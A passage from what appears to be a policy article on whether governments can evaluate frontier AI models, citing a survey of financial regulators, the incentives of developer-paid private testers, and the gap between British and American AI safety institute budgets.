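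The researchers carried out the survey between October 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so some authorities may since have changed their plans. The survey also covered the use of AI in finance, not the testing of frontier models. Still, it is evidence against the idea that public access prepares regulators. Most authorities were not collecting basic data, even though ChatGPT had been available for almost three years when the survey began and 76% of industry respondents relied on OpenAI.

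Disclosure would not fix a government's lack of expertise. An authority that doesn't ask banks which models they use would struggle to judge what a developer's report on a new model means for those banks. Private testers, as in Amodei's proposal, could supply some of the missing expertise. But if developers choose and pay their testers, the testers have a reason to be lenient, and the government still needs enough experts to inspect them.

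Budgets for testing vary widely too. The American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Many poorer countries could not realistically build a similar team. Burnham has offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries. This could spare them much of the cost if American developers and the White House let the institute test new models in time.
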